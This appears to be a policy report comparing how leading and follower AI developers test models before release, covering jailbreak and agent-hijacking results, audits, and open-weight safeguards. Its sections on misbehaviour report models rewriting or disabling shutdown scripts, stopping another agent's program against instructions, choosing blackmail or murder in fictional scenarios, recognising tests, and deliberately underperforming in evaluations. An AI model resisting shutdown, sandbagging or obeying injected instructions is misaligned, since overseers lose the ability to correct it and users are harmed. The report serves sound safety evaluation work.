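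The safety benchmark that the state began building in July 2026 may eventually apply to more developers. Chen reports that a research centre led by China's industry ministry invited companies and experts to help because existing frameworks could not meet the country's needs. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and assess models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The plan combines automated stress tests with human oversight and includes resistance to jailbreaks. The list does not include biological weapons or hacking ability. "Value alignment" could include a model's willingness to deceive its operators, or it could mean agreement with officially approved values. Companies that help build the benchmark may later have their own models tested on it.

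### What no company does

Some weaknesses in testing are as common among leading laboratories as among followers. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on its flagship model assessed by the Future of Life Institute. Expert ratings and exam scores can't replace such a trial because they don't measure how much the model improves what people can do.

Leading laboratories have run such trials before. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model in the Index. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund a laboratory trial in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. The Index found no mention of a controlled trial by OpenAI since its GPT-5 card.

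Anthropic's newer card lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but in describing the tests with people, it mentions no group that worked without the model. Anthropic says it may omit such trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results would probably not change the conclusion. That is reasonable for a minor update, but if every company skips trials for each small step, several steps can add up to a large increase in ability that no one has measured with a trial.

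Independent review is even rarer than outside testing. An outside tester runs its own tests on a model, while an independent reviewer checks whether the company ran its tests properly and drew the right conclusions. The institute found no evidence of such a review at any of the nine companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the current arrangement to students marking their own homework. It calls for audits of all developers no more than about a year behind the state of the art, which would include fast followers.

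Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice, though its auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

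Companies keep much of the control even when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that their testers had at most three weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from pre-release testing, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card. Google publishes its own summary of what testers found. Either company could therefore soften a damaging finding before the public sees it, although neither company's answers suggest that this has happened.

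Meta, a follower, did better than OpenAI, a leader, on the timing of outside tests. Meta reported that outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before its staff began using the model widely, while OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad internal use. The order matters if the danger is that a model misbehaves inside the company, where it may have access to valuable code and systems before release.

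### Can a follower rely on a leader's tests?

If a leader has already tested a similar model and found it safe enough, a follower might reasonably ask why it should pay to repeat the work. The EU's code of practice partly allows for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers must have independent experts evaluate a model unless it is already proven comparably safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

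Leading laboratories make similar comparisons between their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This reasoning works best for knowledge and skill, because a weaker model probably can't complete a dangerous task that a stronger one couldn't complete even without safeguards.

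When Anthropic compares two of its own models, it can run the same tests on both, including versions without safeguards, and it knows how it trained them. A follower usually sees only the leader's public product and a table of scores. Some of the most informative tests are also private. Anthropic's RNA test, for example, uses unpublished sequences so that no model can have learned the answers in training.

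Models with similar general ability can also differ widely in particular skills. Anthropic experimented with training Claude Opus 4.7 to reduce its hacking ability relative to its other abilities. A follower's model with the same overall score but no such training might be considerably better at hacking. The same could happen in biology if only one developer filters dangerous material out of its training data.

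Results from tests of deception and misalignment transfer even less well from one company's model to another's, because these tests measure tendencies that depend on how a company trains its model. These tendencies can differ even between successive models from the same company. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely than recent Claude models to assert something untrue when instructed to.

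The biggest difficulty is that a leader's decision to release a model depends on the model's safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet Anthropic considers only one of them suitable for the general public. Anthropic writes that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A follower that matched Mythos 5 and published the weights would be releasing something much closer to the version Anthropic withheld than to the one it sold, so it could not justify the release by pointing out that Anthropic had released an equally capable model. Even within one company, a decision to release a closed model doesn't settle whether an open one should be released. Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open separately before publishing it.

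Followers can still save money by using leaders' work for comparison. Meta ran its own tests on Muse Spark and compared the results with those of a reference group of other models, which gives some context for the scores without assuming that the models are alike.

It is also safer for a follower to assume that a leading developer's worrying test results apply to its own model than to assume that the reassuring ones do. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December, which would make its general capabilities roughly equal to those of models from the time of Fable 5.1. Anthropic assumes that Fable 5.1's underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Moonshot would be prudent to assume the same about Kimi K3.1 Pro until tests show otherwise.

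## How the released models behave in safety tests

In most published tests, followers' models have complied with harmful requests more readily than recent Claude and GPT models. The gap was very large for DeepSeek in 2025. In 2026 it is smaller for some followers, and its size depends on what testers ask for and whether they leave the host's filters on.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

The earlier results come from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

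For the refusal test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection, or hidden instructions, to turn an AI agent against its user. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Because the user is the victim in these attacks, the results are weaker evidence than refusals of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. NIST announced the ratio but not the underlying rates.

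The announcement had a political purpose. The US Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates", and the government had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The programme was therefore unlikely to produce a similar comparison for xAI or Mistral, though the political purpose doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The results for gpt-oss matter most for comparing training, because OpenAI publishes that model's weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights. These must be the weights of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since outsiders can't download the others. With public jailbreaks, the American models answered 5% to 12% of the harmful requests, and DeepSeek's answered 95% to 100%. If the American range includes gpt-oss, as it appears to, an open model without an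 external filter refused almost as reliably as the closed ones. DeepSeek's poor result would then come from how it trained its models, not from releasing their weights.

A month later, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and Baswa, 2025) reported results for ten commercial models. The three researchers, who work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, used 200 prompts of their own and 180 from an existing benchmark, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% of the time against Mistral Small. Across the ten models, plain requests succeeded 34% of the time, and one well-known jailbreak succeeded 86% of the time.

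Comparing the two extremes is unfair because Opus 4 was Anthropic's largest model and Mistral Small is one of Mistral's smaller ones. A small model's answer about a nerve agent may also be useless. But Mistral Large 3 refused far fewer requests than its peers on AIR-Bench, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro under attack

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI sent DeepSeek's 2026 flagship, V4 Pro, requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but the three kinds of jailbreak they tried worked 98% to 100% of the time in every field. None required expertise in machine learning, and the quickest took about 15 minutes. The model also kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

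The quickest attack reused, word for word, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model. DeepSeek could easily have tried it on V4 Pro before release. Either it didn't, or it did and released the model anyway. Proportionality is a poor defence, since checking for a known weakness is one of the least demanding tests a developer can run.

Struppek and colleagues did not run the same attacks on other companies' models, so their result can't show how far DeepSeek is behind the leading laboratories. Other testers have found that DeepSeek does worse than several other followers. In mid-2026, Neo Research, a Singapore-based AI safety evaluation laboratory, tried a three-year-old jailbreak on Chinese models. The jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are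 learning to detect safety tests*.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, found a similar split on standard refusal and safety benchmarks. Kimi and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 94 out of 100, within 1.4 points of Claude, while V4 Pro averaged 79. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in open models, but it warns buyers against relying on these scores because strong models are close to the maximum on refusals and on resistance to older jailbreaks. Such averages can also include risks that are far from catastrophic. For instance, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 92% and Gemini 3 Pro 88% on benchmarks that include one for social bias, on which Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 45%.

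Kimi's and Nemotron's scores make it hard to treat DeepSeek as representative of followers, or even of Chinese ones. They also weaken the idea that a follower can't afford to train a model to refuse, since Moonshot, unlike Google, isn't far richer than DeepSeek.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed government test of a follower's model in 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so its behavior in safety tests matters.

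CAISI first sent 30 requests for hacking help to GLM-5.2, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as sabotage or evading an organization's defences. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its answers tended to become less detailed, the reverse of what happened with V4 Pro.

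In a second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from the ExploitBench benchmark. In each task, the model gets a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.2 could send up to 300 messages per task and never refused.

The two results are compatible because the ExploitBench tasks do not include a stated hostile purpose. Security researchers write such attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model can't easily tell them apart from criminals. GLM-5.2's refusals therefore mainly stop people who say they mean harm, and an attacker can avoid them by leaving out the motive.

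The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks. This may be because those tasks also lacked a stated bad purpose. According to ZURB, a design company that publishes a technology newsletter, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

Such strictness also blocks defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's models when they tried to break into its systems in July 2026. Refusing to write exploits is a sensible default with anonymous users, but it hinders a security team under attack. Leading laboratories try to solve this by giving vetted users fewer restrictions, which a developer can't do once anyone can download the model.

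In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one.

The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the virology questions in the AI Safety Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as permissive as Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The evidence on biology therefore points more to a difference separating Anthropic and OpenAI from most other companies than to one separating leaders from followers.

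GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI planted instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, and none of the planted instructions succeeded against GLM-5.2. In a second test, which covered only one type of malicious task, an automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. These results look far better than DeepSeek's in 2025. Hijacking harms a developer's own customers, who may take their business elsewhere, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent it that doesn't apply to questions about viruses.

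### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
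|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the network had no active defenders and its designers had built in a route for attackers, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

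The assessment came between the model's launch and the release of its weights, which is the last chance for an outside finding to change the outcome for an open-weight model. Moonshot had four days to consider it and did not hold the weights back for long. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), dated 10 August, already reported tests of the official weights.

Four closed models already available to the public had completed the same attack, but UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the models' usual filters to measure what they could do. Kimi K3's weights come without filters. Moonshot later reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that it came to see the skill as a problem.

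The leading labs' filters may also have indirectly weakened Kimi K3's hacking ability. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy, which could explain why Kimi K3 is better at general tasks than at exploits. This explanation depends on an accusation and a guess about Moonshot's training data. If it is right, a leading lab's caution can keep a particular skill from spreading by distillation, which does somewhat more than delay the danger.

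### Hosted models against bare weights

CAISI's comparisons of refusals have a central flaw. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it ran the American and Chinese models under different conditions:

| What CAISI measured | Closed American models | Open-weight Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Host's filters off | Downloaded weights, no filters |
| Refusals and resistance to hijacking | Host's filters on | Downloaded weights, no filters |

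All the models kept their developers' refusal training, so the comparison of ability is reasonably fair. The comparison of refusals is between models that have filters as well as refusal training and models that have only the training.

CAISI openly acknowledges this and gives a good reason, which is that it tested each model in a form an attacker could get. The results may even overstate GLM-5.2's safety, because CAISI used only prompts to get past the model's refusals, while a skilled user can remove them altogether.

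But these results don't show which company trained its model more carefully, or how well Z.ai protects customers of its own service. CAISI did not use that service and warns that it might have produced different results. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, and many people instead use open models through a host's website or API. For them, what matters is which filters the host applies.

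A fairer test of training would send the same harmful requests to the American models with their filters off. CAISI had versions without filters, which it used to measure ability. In those tests, with trained refusals still active, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. A model can't reach such scores if it refuses most of the work. So on exploit development, the leaders' models do not seem to be much stricter by training than GLM-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the filters around them.

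That is a good way to protect a closed model, but it changes what we can conclude about followers from the comparison. A company that releases weights would need much stronger trained refusals than Claude's to offer equal protection, and nobody has yet shown that such refusals can withstand a determined user. UK AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

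For its November report, Concordia AI tested the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, and helped most in biology. If the filters on Claude and GPT models work about as well, they could account for a large part of the gap that CAISI found in biology. Confirming this would require testing the same American models with and without filters.

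Concordia AI also found that, with guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But when FAR.AI attacked the April version in May, the attacks almost always worked. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have run any filter it chose, so open weights don't explain the failure. DeepSeek either had no effective filter in May or didn't think it needed one. The later results suggest that it has since done better.

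Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 applies the same idea to Moonshot. He tested the model on Moonshot's own service with its filter active, and through another host without one. But he had the model reason step by step only on Moonshot's service, so either the filter or the reasoning could account for a difference in the results.

### Shutdown and other misbehaviour

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to malicious users. Other tests check for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, which is more relevant to the fear that AI systems will escape human control.

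Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. In some of them, Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of these tests. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

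Such a large drop suggests that the model was trying to finish its task more than to preserve itself, and Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly. Operators can reduce the problem by adding a sentence of instructions, but a clear instruction did not always work. In a longer task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

V4.1 Flash still did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Fangcun received no money, computing time or special access from DeepSeek. However, it helped Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors, test Hy4 before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

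Concordia AI found similar behaviour in the August version of V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The similarity between the 39% and 40% figures is probably a coincidence, since the two groups used different models and tests. Concordia AI also judged that V4 Pro has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. It is unlikely to escape control now, but a more capable later model that behaves the same way might.

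Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, but its public summary gives a shutdown rate only for V4 Pro. *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent study of 22 models from nine developers, gives figures for leading laboratories' models on other kinds of misbehaviour. It placed each model in fictional situations where it could commit blackmail, espionage or murder, under instructions ranging from strict safety rules to open permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs under every set of instructions, even when told that nobody would check what they did. Three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) did equally well. DeepSeek V3.2 chose murder in 100% of runs under at least one set of instructions.

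The difference is large, but V3.2 is older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and V4 Pro would have been a fairer comparison. The leading laboratories had also known about this kind of test for some time, because Anthropic developed the best-known version. Their models may have become safer in general, or they may just behave better in fictional scenarios about blackmail and murder. Models from leading laboratories have broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests, so a score near zero in fictional scenarios is limited reassurance.

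### Models that recognise a test

All these results are less certain if models can tell they are being tested. Neo Research measured this in mid-2026 with a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, in which an invented scenario threatens a model's goals or continued operation.

| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude 4.5 Opus | Nearly 80% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 39% |
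| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

The Next Web describes these as rates at which a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. The announcement of a talk on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, describes Kimi's 60% only as the share of test instances in which it showed awareness. The second description is safer, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. To show a change in behaviour, researchers would have to make the same scenario more or less realistic and see whether the model acted differently.

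Models seem to get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near American levels within a few months, as their capabilities improved. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were steadily better at detecting tests, in families that included Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. A high awareness score is therefore poor evidence that a developer was careless, and DeepSeek's low score probably isn't due to its safety work. Clement Neo, who founded Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that companies like Anthropic have at least invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese laboratories have concentrated on capability.

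Testers usually look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning it writes out before answering, but a model may register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models to separate test prompts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, so all six carried some internal trace of the difference, though not a very clear one. Researchers can do this work on any open-weight model, but they need the developer's cooperation to do it on a closed one.

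In most cases, a model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. A model that explains how to make a weapon has given that help whether or not it thought the request was real, but one that declines to blackmail an executive in a fictional scenario may have declined because it recognised the test. The models with the best records in such scenarios come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest awareness of any model that Neo Research tested. The leaders' advantage in these tests is therefore less certain than their advantage in refusing harmful requests. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, which adds to the doubt.

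The shutdown tests are an exception because the model's awareness of being tested may have made the results look worse. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that 80% of Concordia AI's unguarded shutdown runs contained signs that the model knew it was in a test. If the 40% resistance rate comes from the same set of runs, at least half of the runs in which the model resisted contained such signs. The model may have treated the script as a puzzle to solve, and it might behave better, or the same, with a real off switch. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results, and Fangcun gives a similar warning about V4.1 Flash.

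## What releasing the weights changes

A safety test covers one version of a model. People who use a closed model get roughly that version, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, so the tested version is only a starting point. This raises the question of whether publishing weights is careless in itself, however well the developer tested the model.

Whether a developer acts carefully in releasing a model's weights depends mostly on what it tested for. If it tested the model with refusals and filters in place, it checked a version that a determined attacker won't use. Although a release can't be undone, a developer has acted carefully if it first measured what the model can do without those protections and published only after finding little danger.

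### Protections that end with the download

A developer can't enforce filters, monitor use or ban users when a copy of the model runs on somebody else's computer, and it can't repair or withdraw that copy later. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable it.

Developers cannot recall or repair copies of a model that others have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI returned all users to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues found people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could release a corrected version, but it would help only those who chose to install it.

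Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people with the right skills can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already have versions altered to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own business may make it less safe without noticing.

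The size of the largest models offers some protection. Mistral says its newest flagship, Large 4, has a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, everyone else need only download it or find someone who hosts it.

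### Safeguards that can survive release

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard so far, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. One effective method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though Casper and colleagues note that it also discarded many harmless documents.

Even when filtering works, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Casper and colleagues also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and defend it.

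Training a model to resist tampering has gone less well. One method, unlearning, tries to make a finished model lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have reversed such techniques with fewer than 100 training examples. They call the safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it take more resources. That would stop many amateurs, but only until someone with enough resources removes the safeguard and shares the resulting model.

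Testing a deliberately modified version shows the developer what it is about to release, but does not directly protect anyone. This testing matters more as models grow because, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite, the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without them tends to widen with size.

A developer can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, adds a stage between a monitored service and a public download. In this stage, customers train their own versions on the company's computers, so the company can still monitor them and cut them off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes a series of tiers instead of a choice between open and closed.

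Releasing a model in stages improves safety only if a problem found at one stage can stop the next. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 left little time to find problems, let alone fix them. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should halt a release.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an attacker could plausibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

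They first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained the model further for biology, giving it access to a web browser. Separately, they trained it for hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and for biology also with those of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

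| Modified gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse on puzzles; neither completed a simulated network attack without hints |
| Other open models | Generally the best; 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 on outside tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on written questions about creating a biological threat, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline |

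Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have misled OpenAI about the model's biology capabilities. The released version scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts, who scored about 20%.

Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many failures might not matter to someone privately searching published code for flaws, but they would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

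OpenAI's filtering of the training data also seems to have achieved little. The company roughly halved several collections of biology texts before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. But a model may still learn a fact well from half as many documents, so the result is weaker evidence that removing a whole subject would achieve little.

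### The decision and its weaknesses

OpenAI's reasoning rested on two comparisons. The first was with an absolute limit, the "High" level in its safety framework, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a modified gpt-oss that was mostly weaker than o3 was presumably below it too. The second comparison concerned marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount in biology but did not significantly advance what was possible. These findings contributed to what OpenAI describes as a holistic decision to release the model.

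A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the filtered biology texts might have helped the model further. Attackers also have more time, because the weights from August 2025 will still be available when training methods have improved. A test done before release can't include those later methods.

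Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open models as they did OpenAI's gpt-oss, so their comparison probably understates the rivals' worst-case abilities and overstates how much gpt-oss added. The exception to the reassuring results was a new test based on laboratory procedures that experts had never put online, where even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly outperformed its competitors.

Relying on marginal risk is more of a problem over a series of releases. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the best open model before it, no single release adds much, but together they raise the best open-model score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

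The two comparisons led to the same conclusion in 2025, but they could now lead to different ones. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology a month before it released gpt-oss. The best open models of late 2026 are much stronger than either. If one of them exceeds the absolute limit, the next developer to publish a similar model can truthfully claim that it adds little risk, even though a developer applying OpenAI's first comparison would have to withhold the model.

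### Whether later developers did the same

At least one follower has since tested modified versions of its model. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, after training versions of it to comply with harmful requests and measuring their knowledge of weapons and hacking. It also gave four outside organizations early access, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing.

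Thinking Machines found that the modified versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models. The company appears to have removed the refusals without also training the model to be good at biology or hacking, which would make its test less demanding than OpenAI's. It also published its conclusions about the modified versions without the underlying scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Thinking Machines based its release decision mainly on marginal risk, the weaker of OpenAI's two comparisons.

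It is unclear whether Amazon did anything similar for Ergo. Amazon does test for severe risks, but an assessment of a hosted model doesn't automatically carry over to an open one. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that outside reviewers considered that earlier model safe to release with its trained refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring in place. Of these, only the refusals would be included in a download, and users can remove them.

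Ergo's programming skill is also a good reason to test its hacking ability separately, although it doesn't prove that Ergo can hack. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on an internal software-engineering test, compared with 55% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

It is also unclear whether Mistral tested a modified version of Large 4. Mistral offered a preview through its own service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), it trained the model for another three weeks in between, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. The people who tried the preview therefore used a different and weaker model from the one Mistral published, although the sequence looks like a staged release. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant safety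 tests after any material change in training. Mistral advertises the final version as "Trusted by Defenders", but a model that is better at finding flaws will probably help attackers as well.

### Where Z.ai and Concordia AI draw the line

The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. A model crosses its threshold when the risks from its abilities, its possible users and where they run it exceed what society can absorb. A closed model just below its threshold could therefore exceed the one for open models if its weights were released.

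Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like those of an AI developer. Assessing each group separately would be a mistake, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, giving ordinary users a version they could never have made themselves. The developer should therefore assume that ordinary users will eventually have the most dangerous version anyone makes.

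The approach has no numerical limits, and what society can absorb is hard to judge for a model that spreads worldwide. Good screening of DNA orders in one country doesn't protect people elsewhere, so a cautious developer would have to judge its model against the defences of the least prepared countries.

The advice on how much to test is more questionable. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and recommend only light measures for models well below it. But a model well below the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier is far enough past the capability level at which models become dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to review whether gradual improvements across many releases have changed the appropriate threshold.

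Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they lack evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears, and their red lines still cover it. The omission makes some sense, since the most capable systems are mostly closed.

If a hosted model starts resisting shutdown, its developer can repair or withdraw it, but downloaded copies of an open model remain unchanged. Concordia AI's own tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro also suggest that openness matters. The model resisted shutdown more often without guardrails, and anyone running a downloaded copy has none unless they add them. Those results are uncertain, but they are a reason to study the question before concluding that openness makes no difference.

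### The safety case for openness

Open weights also let safety researchers test a model and study its internal activity without the developer's permission. Thinking Machines says such research has shown how shallow refusal training is, a weakness that closed models may well share.

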